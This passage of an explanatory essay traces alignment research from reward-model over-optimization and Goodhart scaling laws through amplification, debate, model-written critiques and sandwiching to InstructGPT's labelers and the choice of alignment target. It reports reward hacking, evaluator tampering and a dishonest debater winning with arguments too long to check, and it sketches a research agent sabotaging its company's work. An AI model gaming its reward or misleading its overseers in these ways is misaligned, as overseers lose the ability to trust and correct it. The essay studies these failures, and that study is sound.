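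The penalty rests on the assumption that the reward model is most reliable on text the original model was likely to write. That's reasonable when labelers have mostly judged such text, but the penalty doesn't rule out text that is both likely and bad. During one training run, a bug reversed the reward, so training pushed the model toward the lowest-rated text while the penalty kept it fluent. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the run had finished.

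The penalty also could not prevent copying. The original model already copied some of the time, so a policy could copy more often without writing anything improbable under that model.

### Past the peak

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues began the next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by improving the labels. They sent out work in large batches, trained the labelers and answered their questions in a shared chat room. On one set of comparisons, labelers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The new labelers also gave low ratings to summaries that simply copied from Reddit posts, whereas the earlier labelers had preferred the first three sentences to a human-written summary 97% of the time. The researchers had filtered the posts differently, but such a large reversal suggests the earlier labelers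 were much of the problem.

The method worked well with better labels. Labelers preferred summaries from a small model trained on feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model trained by imitation that was ten times as large.

Stiennon and colleagues then tested how far they could optimize against a reward model before its scores became useless. They trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, with penalties of different strengths for diverging from the original model, and had labelers compare each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. One of the policies they examined had diverged by 250 nats. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, quality fell even though the reward model predicted that it would keep rising, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with labelers' preferences.

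A learned reward still withstood optimization better than a hand-written one. When the researchers generated many summaries and kept the one with the best ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and much lower than when they selected with the reward model. This counts against the idea that learned proxies are more fragile than hand-written ones.

They also found that the larger of the two main reward models undervalued edits that improved a summary by shortening it, a flaw that optimization could exploit. Human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model did so only 62.6% of the time. The trained policies wrote longer summaries, and controlling for length reduced labelers' preference for them by about five percentage points.

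The argument appears in Stiennon and colleagues' paper, but it rests on experiments rather than the taxonomy. They cite a robotics paper that reported similar behavior in a learned reward function, and Paulus and colleagues on ROUGE. They don't cite *Concrete Problems* or any forum text, although Christiano led the team and Dario Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems*, was a coauthor.

### Fitting curves to the effect

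Human labels cost too much for anyone to trace the whole rise and fall precisely. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the labelers with a large reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained much smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimized answers against a proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

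They used both reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n sampling, in which a policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. For best-of-n, the divergence from the original policy depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

They defined distance as d = √KL and found that these formulas fit the average gold score, counted from zero at the start:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

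reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly further optimization erodes it. Both depend on the proxy's size and training data. To see how the best-of-n formula behaves, take α = 1 and β = 0.25 (illustrative values, not from the paper).

| Distance d | KL in nats | Answers to choose from | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
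| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This is at d = α/2β, which here equals 2, or 4 nats. At d = 4 the true reward is back to zero, so the answer with the highest proxy score among 24 million is on average no better than the policy's first answer. At greater distances, optimizing gives worse results than not optimizing at all.

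Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. With reinforcement learning, both the gains and the losses came at much larger divergences than with best-of-n, so a given divergence in nats doesn't mean the same amount of optimization under the two methods.

With larger proxy reward models, the true score peaked higher and declined more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Yudkowsky had expected more capable systems to find more flaws, but policy size mattered less than his argument might suggest. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy. More search exposed more flaws in the proxy, but a larger policy did not expose more with the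 same amount of search. The researchers tested only two policy sizes in any detail.

They also tested the divergence penalty. In their setup, it worked like stopping training early. It helped determine how far the policy had moved from the original when training ended, but it didn't change the true score at any given distance. They cautioned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

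Researchers could gain more by collecting fresh labels during training. If they divide training into k rounds and fit a new reward model before each one, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra true reward of β × d × log k, so each doubling of k adds the same amount. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that distances add up, and it can't hold for unlimited k. It is consistent with the Atari result that continuing feedback limited reward hacking.

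One of the paper's examples, a riddle, shows that the gold model is itself a fallible stand-in for people, something the curves don't show. The policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the proxy preferred "A sponge." Among 100, it preferred an answer about a tornado, which the gold model scored much lower. Among 30,000, it preferred one about a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured the gap between labels and what people intend. They illustrated that gap with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp, and also cited Armstrong and Mindermann.

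### Using the taxonomy

The paper has a section that interprets its results with Garrabrant's four categories, and the two examples about length in the table above come from there. The regressional effect has an exact formula if true quality and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed. With both averages set to zero,

expected true score = proxy score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

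If the two variances are equal, an answer with a proxy score of 2 has an expected true score of only 1, but the expected true score still rises with the proxy score. The measured curves turn down, so this kind of noise can't fully explain them. Gao and colleagues attributed the downturn mainly to extremal effects, as optimized answers became unlike anything in the reward model's training data. They didn't expect adversarial effects from models this weak and warned that their curves might no longer hold once a system could deliberately manipulate its reward model.

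"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" is the clearest example among the RLHF papers of an analysis that uses an idea from a forum. It cites Manheim and Garrabrant's preprint but not the LessWrong post behind it. It also cites a blog post by Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar on Goodhart's law and an Alignment Forum post by Ajeya Cotra on AI takeover, so its authors weren't avoiding informal sources. They seem to have cited the preprint because one was available.

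The argument changed considerably between Yudkowsky's version and the OpenAI experiments. In Yudkowsky's version, V stands for everything people value, and a powerful AI that maximizes a flawed U might fill the world with tiny molecular smiley faces. V in the OpenAI experiments is only a labeler's preference or a gold model's score, and failure means that the average answer gets worse. These narrower definitions made the argument testable. The experiments also showed that a moderate amount of optimization improves the answers, which the forum argument allows but gives little reason to expect.

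The catastrophe appears only in the limit of the two formulas, where the loss grows without bound as distance increases. Gao and colleagues say this about the extremal effect, but their best-of-n data end at about 10 nats. The treacherous turn had already dropped out of the discussion in 2018. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) discusses the claim that optimizing a flawed goal hard enough would lead to human extinction, and notes that existing papers on Goodhart's law don't directly address which models could be informative about that claim. A curve that fits average answers well neither supports nor refutes the claim.

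### Over-optimization after 2022

The rise and fall isn't unique to RLHF. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the same pattern across a wide range of simulated environments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined newer methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, still rose and then fell, and the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fit the results well. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the effect and may have made it worse.

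Theorists meanwhile returned to the question of when the curse applies, which Arbital had left open. A later Alignment Forum post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, models U as V plus an independent error. It proves that extreme optimization fails when the error has a much heavier tail than V, so that very large errors are much more likely than equally large values of V. Extreme optimization doesn't fail when the error is light-tailed, as in Garrabrant's case.

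Heavy tails also weaken the divergence penalty. Suppose the original model gives some worthless answer one time in a million, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 10,000. A policy that gives this answer one time in a thousand raises its average score by about 10, but its divergence from the original model is only about 0.006 nats, so the penalty is very small. Whether reward models make errors that extreme is an empirical question.

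One reader of the post found it implausible that the error would be independent of V, since proxies usually fail because they behave differently in different situations. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the problem formally without assuming independence. Some of the same researchers have since studied how causal structure affects whether optimizing a proxy helps or harms the intended goal (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, *On the strength of goodhart's law*).

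*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments varied the number of comparisons but produced no explicit law for its effect. That number is what a laboratory most directly pays for. The paper aims to measure how over-optimization limits the performance training can achieve, with accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal.

Definitions of reward hacking have become stricter. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) formally defined it as optimizing a proxy in a way that lowers the true reward, and cited the Atari failures among its examples. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, builds on that definition and treats padded answers, sycophancy, explanations that don't reflect how a model reached its answer, and tampering with the evaluator as ways of exploiting a single gap between the proxy and the true objective.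 Tampering is an adversarial Goodhart effect, a kind that OpenAI's researchers left out of their curves in 2022 because their models were too weak to produce it.

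## Tasks that people cannot judge unaided

Fresh labels limit over-optimization only if the labeler can recognize bad output. The people who watched a simulated hand seem to grasp an object did not recognize that it hadn't. Christiano argued in blog essays that such failures would become more common as AI systems did harder tasks, because once people can't tell good output from bad, their feedback rewards whatever looks good. He proposed that AI systems help people judge the output.

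*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) brought the argument into the research literature. A program can score a game of Go, and people can demonstrate or judge driving, but a single person cannot demonstrate or judge economic policy or the design of a transit system. Waiting to see how a transit system performs would take ten years per data point. Developers would be tempted to use a quicker proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction, and an AI that maximized it might manipulate users into giving high ratings.

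### Amplification

Amplification trains an AI system on answers that a person produces with the system's own help:

1. A person takes a hard question and breaks it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current system answer the easier questions, and the person combines the results.
3. A second model learns to imitate the person's part, which saves the person's time.
4. The system trains on the combined answers until it can produce them directly, and the person uses the improved system for harder questions.

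At first the system answers at random, so the person gets no useful help from it, and the system learns to copy the person's answers to simple questions. Those answers then help the person with slightly harder questions. If the person splits every question into three, an answer five levels up depends on the answers to 243 simple questions, although the person never combines more than three at a time.

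Someone comparing two transit designs might ask which is more useful, what each would cost and what could go wrong. Combining the answers requires value judgments, such as how much risk to accept. Christiano and colleagues hoped the system would learn these judgments along with the necessary skills, which makes amplification a form of value learning.

They also presented amplification as a way around IRL. For tasks beyond human ability, IRL would need a model of how people think that could predict what they would prefer if they had no cognitive limits. They wrote that such a model is "not identifiable, because we never observe the ground truth about ...". Christiano's 2015 essay and Armstrong's theorem both support this point, but the paper cites neither. Amplification doesn't need a separate model of human error, but if the person splits questions or weighs the answers badly, the system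 learns to do the same.

The experiments used five toy problems, with a hand-written program replacing the person. In one, the system had to find where an item ends up after many identical shuffles, and the program split 40 shuffles into 20 followed by another 20. The system learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The researchers acknowledged that this didn't show whether people can break up interesting real problems.

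### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, wrote that they found their method "while trying to better understand amplification". In debate, an opponent looks for the weak point in an answer, so the person doesn't have to think of the right subquestions:

1. Two AI systems receive a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
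4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

Suppose two systems debate where someone should go on vacation. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has to settle only the last point. This method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

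A counting problem shows how debate could settle a question too large for the judge to check. Suppose a debater claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. The debater must then say how many are below 8 and how many are from 8 to 15. The true counts are four and two, so at least one of the debater's figures must be wrong. The opponent picks a wrong one, and the debater splits that range again. After four splits in all, they are arguing about a single number, such as 15, which the judge can check. A range of a billion numbers takes about 30 splits.

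Irving and colleagues proved more generally that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick computations can decide any question in PSPACE. This is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks proposed answers is limited to NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment that used pictures of handwritten digits and a neural network as the judge. From six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. An honest program and a lying one then took turns choosing the pixels. The honest program won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the liar could change its answer during the game.

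Irving and colleagues also worried about human judges, because people tend to accept an argument when they already believe its conclusion. They cited psychological research on this "belief bias" and suggested remedies such as majority votes and training for judges. They thus drew on psychology to make the argument about systematic human error, which was absent from the 2017 preferences paper.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (*Distill*, 2019), Irving and Amanda Askell argued that only experiments could resolve the uncertainties about human rationality, emotion and bias that matter for alignment. They defined human values roughly as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". This correction serves the same purpose as Christiano's error model. They wrote in OpenAI's announcement that the company was starting this research and hiring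 social scientists to do it.

### Summarizing whole books

DeepMind's 2018 agenda included a similar remedy, recursive reward modeling, in which users train assistants on tasks they can judge, then use the assistants' help to evaluate harder tasks. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, described their project as a version of both this method and amplification.

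A program cut each book into about 200 passages. A language model summarized every passage, then summarized those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. The researchers trained the model by RLHF, with labelers writing sample summaries and comparing pairs of the model's summaries. Labelers judged each summary only against the text it directly condensed, so they didn't have to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that judgments on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per data point.

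For the final test, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and more than 15% received a 5. Human summaries sometimes received those scores too, but were much better on average.

Many of the failures came from splitting the task. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance, but the model reported a marriage proposal because it saw too little of the chapter. A slowly growing resentment can disappear from a summary if each sign of it is too minor to mention. Errors in lower-level summaries also accumulated in higher-level ones. Training on all levels worked no better than training on the first part of each book.

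Yudkowsky raised a related objection to amplification on the forum in May 2018, doubting that many short stretches of imitated human thinking would add up to deep understanding and asking how quickly alignment would degrade if the imitation was inexact. Neither the amplification paper nor the book paper cites this objection. Wu and colleagues call it an open question whether real tasks can be split up, and cite a 2020 report on it by Ought, a research nonprofit. The book paper's results support a mild form of Yudkowsky's doubt about deep understanding but have little bearing on the question about alignment, because a bad book summary isn't evidence of bad intentions.

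### Model-written critiques

For OpenAI's next project, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to point out flaws in summaries. Labelers listed as many faults as they could in a summary of some aspect of a text, and some also saw eight critiques written by the model. The summaries came from the model, from people doing the task honestly, and from people who had deliberately planted a subtle flaw so that the researchers had a known error to check for.

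| Result | Without the model's critiques | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws that labelers found | 27% | 45% |
| Model-written summaries in which labelers found any fault | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Critiques of misleading summaries that their writers judged valid | 73% | 71% |

The last row matters because labelers might have accepted whatever the model suggested. Some of the critiques they accepted were bad, but the share was barely higher than among the critiques they wrote on their own. Even with help, they missed more than half of the planted flaws.

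Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can recognize a flaw that it doesn't explain. They had the model write two summaries, then chose between them using either the model's own estimate of whether each was flawed or a person's judgment of how serious the model's critiques of each were. The model's estimate led to better choices, and its advantage didn't shrink in larger models. The researchers concluded that models may have relevant knowledge they "cannot or do not articulate as critiques".

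They also tried a simple version of debate, in which one model output is an answer, the next is a critique, and the answer stands only if the critique fails. They used the model's own score for the critique in place of a human judge. This procedure never distinguished honest summaries from misleading ones as well as the model's direct estimate did, even when it could choose the best of many critiques. Simple debate would therefore probably work less well than ordinary RLHF on this task.

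Saunders and colleagues suggested that one reason for the result is that labelers on such an easy task may err only through occasional carelessness. Debate, they suggested, might help more where people are misled "in systematically biased ways". Christiano had made the same distinction between random and systematic error in 2015. Saunders and colleagues cited no source for it, but they used it to predict when assistance will be useful.

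### Sandwiching

Researchers cannot tell whether an oversight method works if they test it on tasks nobody can judge. Ajeya Cotra proposed a solution in a 2021 Alignment Forum post, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than non-experts but less than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts check the results only at the end. The design became known as sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups.

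*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) described the first such experiment at Anthropic. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable assistant. Some questions came from specialized exams, and others were about a 5,000-word story that participants had only five minutes to consult.

| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
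|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either the people or the model alone, but the test was easier than the situation it was meant to represent. Participants learned the correct answer after each question, so they could find out which ways of questioning the assistant worked. Bowman and colleagues also removed two of the ten participants for doing too well without help. Participants sometimes believed false claims that the assistant made confidently. Even at the highest possible confidence, their combined vote was wrong on 19% of the exam questions.

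### Forum texts in the reference lists

The two papers from 2022 cite the forum much more than the earlier ones do.

| Paper | Forum texts and personal web pages cited | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Yudkowsky's page on the "AI-box experiment" (2002) | An AI may persuade a person to do something dangerous through text alone |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2018 | None | |
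| Wu and colleagues, 2021 | None | |
| Saunders and colleagues, 2022 | Two posts on debate (2020) | Earlier experiments, and the use of a second system to catch deception |
| | "Eliciting latent knowledge" (2021), by Christiano, Cotra and Mark Xu | A model may be unable to put a problem into words |
| | Cotra's post | Using less informed people as labelers and better informed people to check them |
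| Bowman and colleagues, 2022 | Cotra's post | The design of the experiment |
| | Evan Hubinger's "AI safety via market making" (2020) | An alternative to debate |
| | "Eliciting latent knowledge" | Getting more from a model than it reveals when asked |

The availability of academic versions explains the difference better than venue does, since all five papers first circulated as preprints. After 2018, authors could credit amplification or debate by citing a paper, but Cotra's proposal existed only as a post. The 2018 amplification paper gives no source for its argument, but it is an odd case because its first author was also the argument's main source.

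The argument may have appeared in the papers because the people who made it also wrote them, and because it gave researchers something to build. Christiano coauthored the debate, amplification and book papers, and Saunders and colleagues thanked him for discussions. Leike, who had developed recursive reward modeling mostly independently, worked on both the book and critique papers. But authorship wasn't enough, since Christiano was also first author of the 2017 paper that left out the argument about systematic error.

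Sandwiching is better evidence for the second part of the hypothesis. Cotra's forum post described an experiment, and within two years Bowman and colleagues, a group that did not include Cotra, had run a simplified version and credited the post. Personal contact probably helped too, as Cotra gave feedback on their paper.

### Errors hidden in long arguments

An argument that exposed a weakness in these methods appeared in papers more slowly, even though some of the same people made it. Debate requires an honest debater to find the flaw in a false argument. In a 2020 Alignment Forum post, *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, Beth Barnes, Christiano and others reported that a dishonest debater can prevent this by giving an argument so long and complicated that it must contain an error, but neither side knows where.

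In the prime-counting game, the opponent might know that the total is wrong without being able to recount either half. Similarly, an argument might have 100 steps that all look equally sound, exactly one of which is false. An honest opponent who must challenge a single step has a 1% chance of choosing the false one. Otherwise the challenged step is correct, and the liar appears to have won.

William Saunders coauthored this post before leading the critique project. Yet *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* cites the post only among debate experiments with "generally mixed results" and doesn't explain the problem it describes. The choice of task is probably the reason. A labeler can check a critique of a one-paragraph summary against the text, so the post's argument had little bearing on the experiment.

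An earlier safeguard, cross-examination, doesn't solve the problem. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the technique and credits it to a forum write-up by Barnes and Christiano. A debater may question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. That copy doesn't know what the opponent said later, so the opponent can't easily change its story, much as the lying program in the digit game did worse when it had to name its digit in advance. But cross-examination does little to expose a liar whose story is consistent but too long to check.

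Theorists did more to answer the objection. The 2018 theory let the honest side run a simulation for an exponential number of steps, which quickly becomes impossible as problems grow. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed this out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* and designed new rules under which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, which grows far more slowly, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. Their rules also cover AI systems that behave partly at random, a case Irving and colleagues had left open in 2018. The same three researchers proposed another form of debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which addresses the forum objection by name.

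The objection also matters for plans to use debate in practice. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent won't sabotage its company's work. The argument depends on four claims: the agent is good at debate, being good at debate implies that the agent is mostly honest, the agent stays about as honest once in use, and its setting tolerates some errors. The second claim fails if a dishonest debater can win by making claims that are impossible to check. The paper presents the argument as a sketch that depends on solving several open research problems.

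By 2026 theorists were citing the forum work on debate directly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) cites Barnes and Christiano's write-up alongside papers on circuits and communication complexity.

Better rules for the debaters do not remove the human judge's biases. The 2018 debate paper raised this concern, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) concludes that such biases do compromise debate. Its prompts direct a language model to write a debater's turn that argues from fixed evidence to a required conclusion, while a separate style plan controls how the two are connected. Because the evidence is fixed, any change in the verdict would have to come from the presentation.

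## InstructGPT and whose preferences count

Amplification and debate could help a person judge an answer better, but they leave open which person should judge. The best-known forum answer, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), predates LessWrong. It proposed that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer.

### Present wishes and considered ones

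Yudkowsky explained the difference between a person's decision and their volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would carry out his decision but wouldn't help him. "Volition" was Yudkowsky's word for the sense in which Fred wants box B. In a case this simple, people extrapolate without noticing and just say that Fred wants box B.

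The proposal accounts for more thought as well as better information, since someone with another week to think might find a much simpler way to get what they want. It also accounts for wishes people would rather not have. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, though he claims to be protecting others and believes hatred is never a good reason to kill. If Fred outgrew the hatred, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky wouldn't count it as part of Fred's volition. The extrapolation should also include how people would influence one another as they matured.

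Whole societies can be wrong too. People once accepted slavery as normal, and Yudkowsky thought some practice that people accept today might come to look just as bad. An AI that served only present preferences would help keep that practice going.

Because predictions about wiser selves can go badly wrong, Yudkowsky added safeguards. An extrapolation's distance is short if the person would readily agree with it once it was explained, and long if they would find it incomprehensible. The AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes largely agree, and it should need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a mild, confused one held by 60%, so agreement isn't decided by majority vote. The programmers, whom Yudkowsky called "ordinary shmucks", would deserve no larger say than anyone else.

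LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the idea: it would be extremely hard to implement, and human values may not converge. The wiki also reports that Yudkowsky considered his essay on the idea obsolete almost at once. His objection was that he had confused a procedure for asking humanity what it wants with a description of a pleasant world to live in, and it didn't apply to the basic proposal. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* still recommends the proposal, but only for an extremely advanced AI whose developers are extremely confident they can align it on complicated targets.

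### The InstructGPT labelers

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) worked on aligning a much weaker system, GPT-3. They used RLHF to make OpenAI's large language model follow written instructions. Earlier RLHF projects had dealt with games, robots and summaries, which gave labelers little reason to disagree about values. Most of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model came from OpenAI's customers, who could ask about anything. In the training set, 6.9% of prompts contained sensitive content, 7.7% asked for opinionated content and 1.1% asked for a moral judgment.

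The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. They scored candidates on how carefully the candidates replied to sensitive prompts and how well they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were best. The screening therefore selected partly for people who already shared the researchers' judgment. The researchers also asked candidates which cultural groups they could identify offensive speech for, because they wanted a team that covered many groups but couldn't legally hire by demographic criteria.

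Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, none were 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

Pairs of labelers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. Pairs from a second group, which came from the same firms but took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed on 77.3%. These rates don't show whether labelers disagreed because their opinions conflicted or because they were careless. Agreement would be near 73% if labelers were unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly divided on the rest, which would suggest real conflicts of opinion. It would also be near 73% if every comparison divided them about 84 to 16, which could be ordinary carelessness. The training data can't settle this, because usually only one person labeled each comparison.

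The researchers also told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data. For the final evaluations, they asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". They explained that training a model to refuse harmful requests would involve difficult design decisions, which they left for later. The training comparisons therefore reflected a priority that neither the labelers nor the researchers necessarily held.

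The method worked very well by the labelers' standards. They preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

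The second group of labelers preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on data from four fifths of the labelers and tested them on the rest. The models predicted the choices of these new labelers 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on. So InstructGPT had learned more than the quirks of particular contractors. But all the labelers came from the same two sources, so the results are weak evidence about people those sources don't reach.

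### Whom the model was aligned to

In a section titled "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues identified three groups whose preferences had influenced the result.

| Group | Influence on the model | Limits the researchers acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers | Wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers | They were mostly English speakers doing a paid job, and they often disagreed. |
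| Researchers, and through them OpenAI | Wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases | Other instructions might have produced different behavior. |
| Customers | Supplied most of the reward model's prompts | They may want things their own users don't, such as more time spent on a platform. |

Customers weren't typical of the public either. Most had come off a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees, which favored people in the company's networks. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were not claiming any of these groups was the right source of preferences. They considered it impossible to train a system that matches everyone's preferences at once, and suggested models that different groups could adapt to their own values. They added that such models might still affect people outside the group that adapted them.

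Ouyang and colleagues are unusually frank here, but they answer a different question from the forum's. They described whose wishes had counted in one project, as those people expressed them at work, whereas Yudkowsky asked whose wishes ought to count and proposed the wishes everyone alive would have after reflection.

The project did include some limited extrapolation of what users wanted. The instructions for the final evaluations told labelers to favor answers to the question a user meant to ask, and to prefer an answer that corrects a false premise, which amounts to telling Fred about box B. The trained model sometimes failed to correct false premises. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories, including that a sock might help the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers suspected that too few training prompts contained false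 premises.

### Extrapolation and the reference list

Near the end of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues listed instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values as different things an AI could align with. They chose the user's inferred intention "for simplicity" and called for more research, which postponed the broader choice of what AI should align with. They did not mention coherent extrapolated volition, one proposed answer to that question.

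The InstructGPT paper took its list of possible alignment targets from *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), a philosophical article by the DeepMind researcher Iason Gabriel. Gabriel found a difficulty with each target.

| Target | What the AI does | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user literally asks | King Midas got exactly what he asked for. |
| Expressed intentions | What the user means | The user may be misinformed or mean harm. |
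| Revealed preferences | What the user's behavior suggests | Behavior also reflects addiction, malice and low expectations. |
| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and informed | A well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. |
| Interests | What is good for the user | Stealing can be in someone's interest. |
| Values | What it morally ought to do | People disagree about morality. |

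Extrapolated volition is closest to informed preferences, but it partly addresses that difficulty. Fred's extrapolated volition excludes his plan to kill Steve because Fred wants to be rid of his hatred. If he were proud of the hatred, his volition might still include the murder, and the proposal would then rely on other people's wishes to outweigh his.

In a footnote, Gabriel quotes Yudkowsky's definition and cites the 2004 essay. A reader of the InstructGPT paper could therefore reach the forum's answer by following the citation to Gabriel's academic article, then the article's citation to the essay. The question of whose values count is *carried*, as this comparison uses the term, but extrapolation appears only as an item in Gabriel's list.

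The only forum text in InstructGPT's reference list is "Eliciting latent knowledge", cited for research on how far instruction following generalizes. The list also includes "Corrigibility", a 2015 workshop paper coauthored by Yudkowsky, as an example of abstract alignment theory. Ignorance is again an unlikely explanation for the absence of the 2004 essay. Leike, who helped lead the InstructGPT team, had cited it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* as one of several philosophical discussions of alignment, and Gabriel thanked Leike for help with the article.

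At least one of InstructGPT's leaders had left extrapolation for later rather than discarding it. A year after InstructGPT, Leike (2023) took up the idea openly in *A proposal for importing society's values*, subtitled "Building towards Coherent Extrapolated Volition with language models". Leike observed that chatbots already had to decide whether to refuse a racist joke or what to tell someone who asks about abortion, and that future systems might help decide which drugs are safe to approve. Leike wanted something people could build in the medium term, and noted that the post didn't necessarily represent the company's views.

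### A modest target

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay offers some support for OpenAI's choice. He advises a helpful friend not to extrapolate someone's wishes beyond what that person would readily agree to, because people predict each other badly and like to meddle. He thought different precautions apply to a genie, which shouldn't grant a disastrous wish just because its owner insists. InstructGPT was much more like the friend. It wrote stories and brainstormed ideas, and a user who disliked the result could ignore it.

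Aiming at considered wishes might also have given OpenAI more power over its users. Labelers would have had to guess, under rules written by the researchers, what a stranger would want after years of reflection. The comparisons couldn't have shown whether the guesses were right. Gabriel similarly points out that informed preferences require a filter on the preferences people actually show. The filter has to come from outside the data, like the normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

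The user's intention is an incomplete target even for a chatbot, because what the user intends can harm other people. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their models' greatest limitation was perhaps that the models usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The researchers also measured intention indirectly, because contractors had to infer from the prompt alone what an unknown customer meant. The main measure of success was which answer the contractors preferred.

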